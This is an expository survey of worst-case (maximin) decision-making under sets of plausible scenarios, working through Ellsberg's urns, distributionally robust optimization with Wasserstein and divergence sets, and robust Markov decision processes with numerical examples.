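# How the choice of plausible scenarios shapes the behavior of worst-case-reasoning AI agents

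## Worst-case reasoning and the set it depends on

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses what to do, such as a person or a program steering a robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which can be a single decision, such as taking the slow road, or a plan for every situation it might meet. How well a policy turns out depends on facts the agent doesn't control and often doesn't know, such as the weather or the behavior of other agents. A scenario is one hypothesis about those facts, specific enough to determine each policy's expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

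The usual textbook agent settles on one scenario, its best estimate, and picks the policy with the highest expected value there. A worst-case-reasoning agent keeps several scenarios in play at once, and these make up its plausible set. For each policy it finds the scenario in the set where that policy does worst. The expected value in that scenario is the policy's worst-case value, and the agent picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest. This is the maximin rule:

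$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\,U(\pi)\,]$$

Here π is a policy, *C* is the plausible set, *P* is a scenario in it and *U*(π) is the policy's payoff. The worst case is the scenario an opponent would pick after seeing the policy, though no such opponent need exist. Each policy is judged by its own worst scenario, so two policies may be judged by different hypotheses about the world.

If the set has only one member, each action has only one expected value, so the rule becomes ordinary expected-value maximization. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, treats the standard Bayesian agent, who has a single probability for everything, as this special case. Current work on AI alignment uses the same rule. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, take the lowest expected reward of each available action across a set of distributions and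 define the value of a hypothesis as the highest of these.

### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

The usual reason for using a set of distributions, even though a single one is much easier to work with, goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the probabilities are known or can be calculated, as with dice. Under what people now call Knightian uncertainty, the agent has no probabilities.

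Many ordinary decisions fall in between. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) looked up the ten-year risk of heart disease for an imaginary 70-year-old smoker on five medical websites and got answers from 25% to 53%. It isn't clear how he should weight these answers in an average, and it would be odd for him to rely heavily on the result. The range is closer to what he knows.

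In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg turned the distinction into a test. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds exactly 50 of each. A bet pays 100 dollars if the ball drawn is the color bet on. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known ratio, whether they are betting on red or on black.

No single probability fits both answers. The first preference would mean that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and the second would mean the same for black, but one of the two colors must come up. A plausible set can fit both answers. If the share of red could be anything from 0 to 100%, each bet on the unknown urn has a worst-case value of 0 dollars, compared with 50 dollars for the known urn. A narrower range of 30% to 70%, which Hill uses, also fits both answers, since each bet on the unknown urn then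 has a worst-case value of 30 dollars.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer red to black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The maximin rule ranks the bets the same way, as the last column shows. These preferences violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets only adds a win on yellow to both bets in the first pair, yet the preference reverses. When Ellsberg tried the examples on people, Savage was among those who kept these preferences after reflection.

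Maximin doesn't fit everyone's choices, since a small minority preferred the unknown urn and some people were indifferent. Knight had considered a nearly identical pair of urns and supposed that a person ignorant of the proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal. People's choices between the urns show that many sensible people consistently, and after reflection, treat ignorance differently from a known fifty-fifty chance, but they don't prove that maximin is the right rule.

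### Where the rule comes from

Abraham Wald built the rule into statistical decision theory. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, starts with the set of all distributions that might have produced the data and a loss for each pairing of a true distribution with a decision. A minimax solution minimizes the largest expected loss, which is maximin with the signs reversed. Wald proved that such solutions exist under rather weak conditions, and in a book the following year he recommended them for cases where the experimenter has no prior distribution.

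The step from statistics to a general account of choice is due to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, begin with nothing but a person's ranking of bets. They then ask which conditions make the ranking look as though the person were applying maximin. Most of their conditions are standard ones, such as transitivity. Two matter here:

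- Certainty-independence: someone who prefers one bet to another keeps that preference after diluting both with the same sure prospect. (The classical axiom demands this for dilution with any third bet whatever.)
- Uncertainty aversion: if two bets are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The unknown urn illustrates uncertainty aversion. If the share of red is between 30% and 70%, a 100-dollar bet on either red or black is worth 30 dollars in the worst case. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose the color, its chance of winning is half the share of red plus half the share of black, which is always one half. The worst-case value is therefore 50 dollars. Ellsberg noted that subjects who could pick their own color might start flipping coins. An expected-value maximizer would gain nothing from the coin, but a maximin agent can strictly prefer to randomize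 because mixing cancels out uncertainty it cannot quantify.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a ranking meets the conditions if and only if it matches maximin over some closed, convex set of distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Unless the person is indifferent to everything, only one such set fits their ranking.

The "if and only if" means that an agent can use any closed, convex set and still satisfy the axioms. An agent that allows the share of red to run from 49% to 51% satisfies them just as well as one that allows 0 to 100%. The axioms therefore support the form of the rule but don't determine which set to use.

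Gilboa and Marinacci point out that the set depends on both information and taste, so it need not match the evidence. Someone may use a narrow set because they know a lot, or because not knowing doesn't bother them much. An economist can try to infer a person's set from their choices, but someone building an AI agent has no earlier choices to consult and must specify either the set or a procedure that produces it.

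### What a larger set costs and what it buys

Adding scenarios to a plausible set can lower a policy's worst-case value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because the old worst scenario is still in the set. The value falls if any added scenario is worse. This holds for every policy, so the highest worst-case value among them cannot rise either. Decision theorists use the same fact to compare how averse agents are to uncertainty. Hill explains that, of two maximin agents with the same utilities, one is at least as averse to uncertainty as the other exactly when its set contains the other's.

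In return for the lower value, the agent gets a guarantee that is more likely to hold. If the true scenario is in the set, the policy's real expected value cannot be below its worst-case value, because the worst-case value is the lowest expected value across the set. The agent doesn't need to know which scenario is true or how probable each one is. The guarantee covers only averages, so a single attempt can still go badly. If the true scenario is outside the set, the argument gives no bound.

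For example, a delivery robot can take a fast mountain road or a slow valley road, or stay in its depot. The probability of ice is *p*. The fast road earns 10 and ice there subtracts 1,000, so its expected value is 10 − 1000*p*. The slow road earns 6 and ice there subtracts 100, so its expected value is 6 − 100*p*. Staying in the depot is worth 0. The robot treats every *p* from 0 up to some limit *u* as plausible.

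Both roads get worse as ice becomes more likely, so the worst scenario is always *p* = *u*. The fast road has the higher worst-case value when 10 − 1000*u* exceeds 6 − 100*u*, which is when *u* is below 4/900, or about 0.44%. Above that, the robot takes the slow road until *u* passes 6%, when the slow road's worst-case value falls below zero and the robot stays in the depot. If the true probability of ice is 2%, the actual expected values are −10 for the fast road, 4 for the slow road and 0 for staying.

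| Limit *u* | Fast, worst case | Slow, worst case | Choice | Worst-case value of choice | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 5.8 | Fast | 8 | −10 |
| 1% | 0 | 5 | Slow | 5 | 4 |
| 4% | −30 | 2 | Slow | 2 | 4 |
| 8% | −70 | −2 | Stay | 0 | 0 |

Only the limit changes from row to row, while the robot's goals and reasoning stay the same. As the limit changes, the robot's behavior goes from reckless to sensible to idle. The worst-case value of the chosen policy necessarily falls steadily down the table, while its real expected value rises and then falls.

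With *u* at 0.2%, the robot counts on an average of at least 8 and gets −10. With *u* at 8%, its guarantee holds, but it delivers nothing. In the 1% row, the set misses the truth and the guarantee fails (5, when the real value is 4), yet the robot still takes the right road, which shows that a set can be wrong about the world and still be good enough for the decision.

The lower end of the range does not affect the robot's choice here. A robot that has ruled out every *p* below 1% behaves exactly like one that considers the full range from 0 to 4%. Evidence changes a maximin agent's choice only if it removes a scenario that was the worst one for some policy.

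### Kind, size and shape

Whoever draws the boundary of a plausible set makes three choices, and it is easy to run them together.

One is whether the set contains outcomes or probability distributions. The robot's set contained probabilities of ice. If it contained the outcomes "ice" and "no ice" instead, the worst case for either road would be certain ice, with values of −990 and −94, and the robot would never leave the depot, however rare ice was. Ellsberg found the same problem with the urns. A person who looks only at the worst single payoff should be indifferent among all the bets, since each can pay nothing, but people did not choose that way. The same distinction separates two branches of optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe how researchers began taking worst cases over distributions because of worries that worst cases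 over single outcomes were too conservative.

The most visible choice is the size of the set, which was the number *u* in the robot's case. Many methods start from a nominal model, the single best estimate, and include every scenario within some radius of it. At radius zero, the set contains only the nominal model, and the agent maximizes expected value under that model.

The shape of the set is determined by which combinations of possibilities it allows, and it can matter even when the range of each separate quantity stays fixed. Suppose the robot's journey has two legs, each with a fast and a slow road that have the same payoffs as before, and the probability of ice on each leg ranges from 0 to 0.6%. If both probabilities can be at their maximum together, the worst-case value is 20 − 12 = 8 for going fast on both legs, 12 − 1.2 = 10.8 for going slow on both, and 9.4 for mixing the roads,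 so the robot goes slow. Now suppose the robot knows that the two probabilities add up to at most 0.6%, perhaps because there is only one cold spot along the way. Each probability can still range from 0 to 0.6%, but going fast on both legs now has a worst-case value of 14 and going slow on both has 11.4, so the robot goes fast.

Adding all mixtures of the scenarios in a set can change the set's shape, but it doesn't change any worst-case value. The expected value under a mixture of two scenarios lies between the values under each, so a mixture can never be strictly worse than both. This is why many of these theories can assume convex sets without loss of generality.

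### What five methods put in the set

Distributionally robust optimization uses a set of probability distributions over uncertain data, often all those within a chosen radius of a nominal model. Robust Markov decision processes, which model sequential decisions, use a set of transition models, which specify how likely each action is to lead to each next state. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives the simple example of a robot whose chance of moving forward successfully may be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. A quantilizer samples from the better actions in a trusted base distribution, and it guards against every hidden cost function whose average cost would stay low if the agent simply followed the base distribution. A pessimistic Bayesian agent uses a set of whole world models, keeping only those to which it still assigns enough probability after its observations. In infra-Bayesianism,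 each hypothesis describes part of the world and leaves the rest open, and the set contains every way of filling in the rest. Kosoy and Pathak represent what a hypothesis allows for each action by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions.

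## Sets of probability distributions around an estimate: distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization applies the maximin rule to decisions whose outcome depends on uncertain data. It comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning things like stock, routes and investments. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before seeing the demand. Scarf's seller knew only the mean and variance of demand. Like Wald, this field counts losses instead of payoffs, so the agent minimizes the highest expected loss:

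$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\,h(x,\xi)\,]$$

Here *x* is the decision, ξ is the uncertain data (such as tomorrow's demand or next year's returns), and *h* is the loss. *C* is the plausible set, which this literature calls an ambiguity set, and each scenario *Q* in it is a probability distribution for ξ.

The agent usually has a sample of past values of ξ. It could give each of the *N* observations probability 1/*N* and choose the decision with the lowest average loss, but that decision tends to do worse on new data than on the sample. This is because, when there are many decisions to compare, the one that looks best on the sample does so partly by luck. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, liken this "optimizer's curse" to overfitting in statistics. Taking the worst case over a set of distributions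 around the sample counteracts it, because a decision then has to do well on data that differ somewhat from the data observed. The kind of set determines which differences are taken into account.

### Moment sets, divergence balls and Wasserstein balls

A moment set contains every distribution with certain summary statistics, typically a given mean and variance. Suppose a shop knows that daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. One distribution with that mean and variance puts 96% of the probability on a demand of exactly 100, 2% on 50 and 2% on 150. No real shop has demand like that, but the distribution is still in the set. It is also the worst case for the probability that demand is at least 50 away from the average, which it puts at 4%. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, that probability is less than one in a million.

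More data does not solve this problem. As its records grow, the shop can narrow the margin of error it allows around its estimates of the mean and variance. But even when it knows both exactly, the set still contains every distribution with that mean and variance, including those that years of records have ruled out.

A divergence ball starts from a nominal model, usually the observed sample, and contains the distributions whose probabilities don't differ too much from it. The best-known measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ in the sample and *q*ᵢ in the scenario, the divergence is

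$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)=\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite if the scenario gives any probability to an outcome that never appeared in the sample, since *p*ᵢ is then zero. A Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius therefore contains only reweightings of the observed outcomes. A scenario in the ball can make a recorded bad day much more common, even if that record was an error, but it cannot include a kind of bad day that isn't in the records.

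Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood set. It contains the distributions under which the observed data would have been reasonably likely. This set does allow unseen outcomes, with a total probability of up to 1 − *e*^(−*r*) for a radius of *r*, or 4.9% for a radius of 0.05. The limit is the same however far the unseen outcomes are from the observed ones, because the formula depends only on probabilities, not on how different the outcomes are.

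Wasserstein balls take into account how far probability moves. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Moving 1% of the probability by 5 units therefore uses up 0.05 units of the radius. A scenario in the ball can put a lot of probability on new outcomes close to the observed ones, or a little on remote ones. The probability that lies at least *d* away from every observation can be at most the radius divided by *d*.

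These differences affect whether the set can contain the true distribution. Quantities such as returns or temperatures vary continuously, so a new value almost never repeats an old one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that for such quantities, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample contains the true distribution with probability zero, however much data there is. Reversing the divergence doesn't help, because every distribution in a likelihood set must put some probability on each exact observed value, and a continuous distribution puts none there. A Wasserstein ball contains both discrete and continuous distributions, so it can include the true one.

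However, a set that excludes the true distribution can still give a correct bound on the loss. Kuhn and colleagues cite Lam's result on likelihood balls whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. As data accumulate, the worst-case loss over such a ball becomes the tightest upper bound available at a fixed level of confidence, even for continuous data.

Wasserstein balls have a weakness of their own, because a small probability of an extreme outcome can make the worst-case loss infinite. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, every observation is 0 and the loss is the square of the outcome. A scenario that puts probability ε/ρ on the outcome ρ, and the rest on 0, is at distance ε from the estimate. Its expected loss is ερ, which grows without limit as ρ does, so the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius. If all the agent's options have losses like this, it cannot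 rank them. The problem goes away if losses grow no faster than in proportion to the outcome, or if the agent can set a limit on the possible outcomes.

### The same data, two decisions

A driver parks beside a river every day and has kept records for 100 days. Parking on a nearby hill is always safe but requires a long walk.

| Water level | Days observed | Loss by the river | Loss on the hill |
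|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 90 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 m | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 m (flood) | 0 | 50 | 2 |

Based on the records alone, the expected loss is 0.1 for parking by the river and 2 for parking on the hill. With a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius, the driver still parks by the river. The most pessimistic reweighting would put all the probability on the 1-meter level, where the expected loss from parking by the river is 1, still less than the hill's 2.

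With a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05, the driver parks on the hill. The worst scenario moves 5% of the probability from the 1-meter level to the flood, a distance of 1, and each unit of probability moved adds 49 to the loss. The worst-case loss by the river is then 0.1 + 0.05 × 49 = 2.55, which is more than the loss of 2 on the hill. The driver switches to the hill at a radius of about 0.039.

With a likelihood set of radius 0.05, the driver also goes to the hill, because the flood can then have a probability of 4.9%. But this set would allow the same 4.9% for a water level of 101 meters if the driver had listed that level as possible, while the Wasserstein ball would allow no more than 0.05%.

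A Kullback-Leibler ball can be more cautious than a Wasserstein ball. Suppose 99 records show a value of 0 and one shows a disaster at 100. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 can raise the probability of the disaster only from 1% to 1.05%, because Wasserstein distance grows with how far probability is moved, and 0 is far from 100. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 can raise it to about 5.5%, though the two radii are in different units, so equal numbers don't mean equal caution. Roughly, Kullback-Leibler balls protect against misjudging how often known outcomes happen, while Wasserstein balls protect against outcomes slightly different from those seen so far.

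Finding the worst case looks much harder when there are infinitely many distributions to search, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for a Wasserstein ball it often reduces to an ordinary optimization problem. The key step is to replace the limit on total movement with a price λ per unit of movement:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\xi)]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\xi}\big(\ell(\xi)-\lambda\,\lVert\xi-\hat\xi_i\rVert\big)\Big\}$$

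Here ℓ is the loss of a fixed decision, ε is the radius and the ξ̂ᵢ are the observations. In the parking example, the best price is 49, at which moving probability to the flood breaks even, and the formula again gives 0.1 + 49ε.

### Averaging the worst losses

Another way to limit reweighting is to cap it directly. The plausible set then contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/*q* times as probable as the nominal model does, for some fraction *q* between 0 and 1. For continuous outcomes, the cap applies to the ratio of the densities.

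To find the worst case, an opponent would raise the probability of the highest-loss outcome to the cap, then do the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Since each of these outcomes gets 1/*q* times its nominal probability, the total reaches 1 when the opponent has covered the worst fraction *q* of the nominal distribution, and all other outcomes get probability zero. The worst-case loss is therefore the average of the worst fraction *q* of losses, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk.

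For example, suppose there are ten equally likely losses: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 20. Their average is 4.3. If *q* is 20%, no outcome can become more than five times as likely, so each probability can rise from 10% to at most 50%. The opponent puts 50% on each of the two largest losses, which makes the worst case 15. When *q* is 100%, the cap allows no change, so the worst case is the average. As *q* approaches zero, the worst case becomes the largest loss.

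Conditional value at risk is usually presented as a risk measure for someone who knows the probabilities but particularly dislikes bad outcomes. The calculation shows that such a person behaves just like someone who cares only about averages but doubts the probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues describe a general theorem that any risk measure equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions if it satisfies a continuity condition and a standard list of axioms, called coherence. An observer who sees only an agent's choices therefore can't tell whether the agent particularly dislikes bad outcomes or doubts the probabilities.

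### Setting the radius

A Wasserstein ball is useful only with a sensible radius, and statistics offers a way to choose one. As a sample grows, it gets closer to the distribution it came from, and a measure-concentration theorem bounds how far away it is likely to be. Suppose the observations are independent draws of *m* uncertain quantities, and extreme values are sufficiently rare. To include the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, it is enough, once the sample is large, to use the radius

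$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2 N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}}$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that depend on *m* and on how rare extreme values are. The guarantee then holds with at least that probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also prove that if the radius shrinks at a suitable rate, the worst-case loss converges to the lowest expected loss possible under the true distribution.

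The trouble is that the radius shrinks very slowly when there are many uncertain quantities. With ten of them, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found the resulting decisions over-conservative in practice, for three reasons:

- The known constants are loose, so the ball misses the truth far less often than the permitted β.
- The worst-case loss may be a valid upper bound even when the truth is outside the ball.
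- The formula takes no account of what the particular sample looks like.

They therefore recommend using the theorem to justify the method and choosing the actual radius by validation. In the simplest version, the agent sets aside part of its data, uses the rest to compute the best decision for each of many candidate radii, and keeps the radius whose decision does best on the part set aside.

### The portfolio experiment

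To see how the radius affects results, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated an investor who divides money among ten assets. Each asset's return was the sum of a factor common to all ten and a part of its own, both normally distributed. The asset-specific part averaged 3% for the first asset, 6% for the second and so on up to 30%, and its risk rose with its average. The investor saw only 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns and minimized the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. Because the researchers knew the true distribution, they could calculate how well each portfolio would perform under it. They repeated the simulation 200 times.

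In all the simulations, the portfolios' true performance first improved and then got worse as the radius grew from zero. The share of runs in which the guarantee held never fell as the radius grew. It rose sharply toward 100% near the radius with the best performance, so performance began to decline once the guarantee almost always held. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could not prove that this pattern must occur.

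An investor who wants the best returns and one who wants a dependable guarantee may therefore need different radii. For the first purpose, the researchers compared two ways of choosing the radius by validation. One used 80% of the data to compute portfolios and 20% to test them. The other, five-fold cross-validation, repeated the test with each fifth of the data set aside in turn and averaged the chosen radii. Cross-validation gave slightly better portfolios and a much more reliable guarantee, but took five times as much computation. With a radius chosen by the 80/20 split, the method tended to beat both the investor who trusted the sample and a rival robust method based on a statistical test of fit.

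For the second purpose, they drew 50 new samples from the original one with replacement (bootstrapping) and chose the smallest radius at which the guarantee held in the desired share of those samples. They aimed for 90% and 75%, and in both cases the guarantee held noticeably more often than the target.

The chosen radii shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Going from 30 to 3,000 observations cut them by a factor of about ten, while the concentration formula for ten assets implies a factor of about 1.6. This supports the complaint that the formula is too pessimistic. However, past and future returns in the experiment came from the same distribution, so the only error to guard against came from the limited sample.

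At the other extreme, a very large radius makes the investor put 10% in every asset, regardless of the data. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal first proved that extreme ambiguity leads to equal weights, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive it again from their own formulas. In their setting, the worst-case loss is the loss on the sample plus a penalty proportional to the radius. The penalty also depends on how steeply the portfolio's loss can rise when returns change. An opponent who can move returns only a limited amount does the most damage by moving only the return of the asset in which the investor holds the most, so the penalty is proportional to the largest holding. With the experiment's settings, it is 51 times the radius times that holding. When the radius is large, the penalty outweighs any differences between the assets in the sample, so the investor makes the largest holding as small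 as possible by holding all assets equally.

The robot in the depot did nothing when the set was large. This investor diversifies instead, but only because all the money must go into the ten assets. If cash with a guaranteed return were an eleventh option, holding it would add nothing to the penalty, and at a large enough radius the investor would put all the money in cash.

### Learned centers and radii

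The ball can be centered on a predicted distribution instead of the sample. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses one model to produce the nominal distribution and another to predict the radius from features of the problem, such as the sample size or the volatility of the data. The argument for the guarantee still works, provided the true distribution lies within the predicted radius of the center often enough.

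To make sure that it does, Guo adapts conformal prediction, a technique for attaching reliable error margins to the output of any model. It requires a collection of similar tasks for which the truth is known and which were not used to train the radius model. For each task, the shortfall is the distance from the center to the truth minus the predicted radius, so it is negative if the prediction was too large. With 100 tasks and a target of 95%, one adds the 96th smallest shortfall to the predicted radius for the new task. If the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could equally well have come at any place in the sequence, its own shortfall is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The chance that it is no larger than the 96th smallest of the old shortfalls is therefore at least 95%.

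The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it holds only on average over tasks, so some types of task can do much worse. It fails if the new problem differs systematically from the old ones. It also requires at least 19 tasks to give a finite radius at 95%. With 12 tasks, the rule uses the 13th smallest shortfall, which doesn't exist, so the only safe radius is infinite. Guo couldn't use the conformal method on real financial data because there were too few past periods to calibrate on. The truth was also never directly observable in that data, so Guo had to compare the model with the returns that followed.

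Guo first tested the approach on newsvendor problems with five kinds of demand and samples of 20 to 500 observations. Regret here is how much more the chosen decision costs than the best decision for the true distribution.

| Center | Radius | Truth inside ball | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Learned | Learned, uncorrected | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
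| Learned | Learned, conformal | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned | Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The conformal radius met its target overall across the 25,000 test problems, but the rate varied from 84% to 98% between combinations of demand type and sample size. The uncorrected radius had already met the target. Regret was the same for all three learned-center rules, although one used a radius more than twice as large as the others. In this problem an unsold item costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4, so the loss can rise by at most 4 for each unit of change in demand, whatever the seller ordered. The penalty for uncertainty is therefore the same for every order and can't affect which one the seller chooses. The radius affects only the loss the seller can guarantee, so the higher regret comes from the learned center.

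In simulated portfolio problems, the conformal correction raised the share of balls that contained the true distribution from 81% to 95%, with no detectable effect on regret. A ball centered on the sample, with a radius set by bootstrap, never contained the true distribution in 4,000 tasks, but its worst-case loss was a valid upper bound every time. These shares are rough because Guo used an approximate distance, which differed from the exact one by 25% on average in a small check.

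Learned sets became less reliable when conditions changed. Guo trained a model to adjust the center to the circumstances of each task. The calibrated ball contained the true distribution 94.7% of the time in circumstances like those in training, 76.2% when a key input was higher than any seen before, and 19.4% when the model's assumptions were deliberately wrong. A ball around the plain sample contained it 95.5% and 68.9% of the time in the same last two tests. In a separate sequence of 1,500 observations with a sudden change, a rule that kept adjusting its radius recovered after 123 observations, while a rule calibrated once never recovered.

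The result of Guo's test on real returns is much like the case described by the theorem about extreme ambiguity. Between 2007 and 2025, a simulated investor in 49 American industry portfolios used a learned radius with an added safety margin and earned 10.38% a year with a volatility of 20.8%. Holding equal amounts of all 49 earned 10.25% with a volatility of 21.0%. The larger radius made the ball more likely to cover the returns that followed, but the investor ended up with very close to equal weights.

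Choosing the radius statistically also requires assumptions that the agent can't fully check from data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the simpler task of finding a threshold that a future value will stay below with a chosen probability. Both methods can give a stronger guarantee than Guo's average over tasks, because the threshold works for all but a small fraction of the samples the agent might have drawn. The conformal correction needs no knowledge of the distribution, while a proven Wasserstein radius depends on properties of the distribution that the agent doesn't know, such as how rare its extreme values are. In exchange, the Wasserstein guarantee covers every distribution in the ball. If the future may differ from the past, both methods need a limit on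 how large the difference can be. Long and colleagues take that limit as given, and a sample of past data can't supply it.

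## Sets of transition models: robust Markov decision processes

The driver and the investor in the last section each made one decision. Many agents make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation they face next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A transition probability is the chance that taking a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay.

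Transition probabilities are usually estimates from limited data, and small errors in them can make a policy that looked optimal perform badly. A robust Markov decision process therefore applies the maximin rule to a set of plausible transition models. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973, though the field became active only in the mid-2000s.

### The robust Bellman equation

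The value of a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from there. It equals the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The Bellman equation states this for every state at once, and its robust version adds a minimum:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Here *v*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, *r* is the reward, and *C*ₛ,ₐ contains the plausible distributions over the next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*.

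The agent can solve the equation by starting with any guess at the values and correcting it repeatedly. In each round, it finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest result for each state and action under the current guess. For each state, it then picks the action whose lowest result is highest, and that result becomes the state's new value. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the only solution.

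Suppose a machine earns 10 a day if its owner runs it hard and 7 if the owner runs it gently. Once it breaks, it never earns anything again. The best estimate of the daily chance of breaking is 5% under hard use, but anything up to 20% is plausible. Under gentle use the estimate is 2% and the limit is 4%. With γ at 0.9 and a first guess of zero, the calculation for a working machine goes like this:

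| Round | Hard, worst case | Gentle, worst case | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Limit | 47.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

In the early rounds the machine's future looks worth little, so hard use is the better choice. From the fourth round on, its future is worth protecting, so the robust owner runs it gently. An owner who trusted the best estimates would run it hard, because under those estimates hard use is worth 69.0 and gentle use 59.3.

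### Rectangularity

The equation takes the minimum separately for each state and action. This is correct only if an opponent could choose the worst distribution for each state-action pair independently, so that any plausible distribution for one pair can occur together with any plausible distribution for another. A set with this property is called (s,a)-rectangular because, in a rectangle, the range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the value of the other.

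In an s-rectangular set, the opponent still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. Suppose a robot can leave a room by two doors, and knows only that the two doors' chances of being stuck add up to at most 20%. If it always uses the left door, its worst-case chance of getting out is 80%, because that door could have the whole 20%. If it tosses a coin to choose, its chance is at least 90%. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, both doors could have a 20% chance of being stuck, so tossing a coin would not help. An agent with an s-rectangular set may need to randomize, for the same reason as the bettor at Ellsberg's unknown urn, while an agent with an (s,a)-rectangular set never needs to.

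Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that linking the actions in this way typically leads to better policies when the set comes from data. Linking them used to make the calculation slow, but their algorithms often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

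Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it lets the opponent choose separately in each state, as the agent does. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's choice of action in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, so it can improve its policy state by state. With a rectangular set, an opponent facing a fixed policy has a Markov decision process of its own, in which its "actions" are the plausible transition probabilities in each state. A single transition model is therefore the worst for every starting state. Rectangularity also keeps the agent's plans consistent over time.

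Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all cases. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses what can be pictured as a network of towns joined by one-way roads. The agent has no choices to make and earns a reward only in its home town, so the opponent tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The opponent's choices in different towns are linked, because the probabilities of entering each town must add up to 1, just like the probabilities of leaving it. Its best option is a route that passes through every other town exactly once before returning home, if one exists. Finding the worst-case value would therefore show whether there is such a route, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

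An agent may also need memory. Suppose there are two levers and two plausible models. In one model, the first lever always gives a reward and the second never does, and in the other model the levers are reversed. An agent that ignores the past can guarantee winning only half the time on average, by choosing a lever at random each time. An agent with memory can try one lever, see whether it gives a reward, and win every time after that.

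This advantage disappears if the set also contains averages of the two models, because in one average each lever gives a reward with probability one half on every pull. Averaging transition probabilities amounts to a new draw at every step, and nothing the agent learns from one draw helps with the next. The rule that adding mixtures never changes a worst-case value does not apply here, because it concerns a single draw that decides which scenario is true from then on. Convexity therefore matters for s-rectangular sets, because it guarantees that some optimal policy needs no memory.

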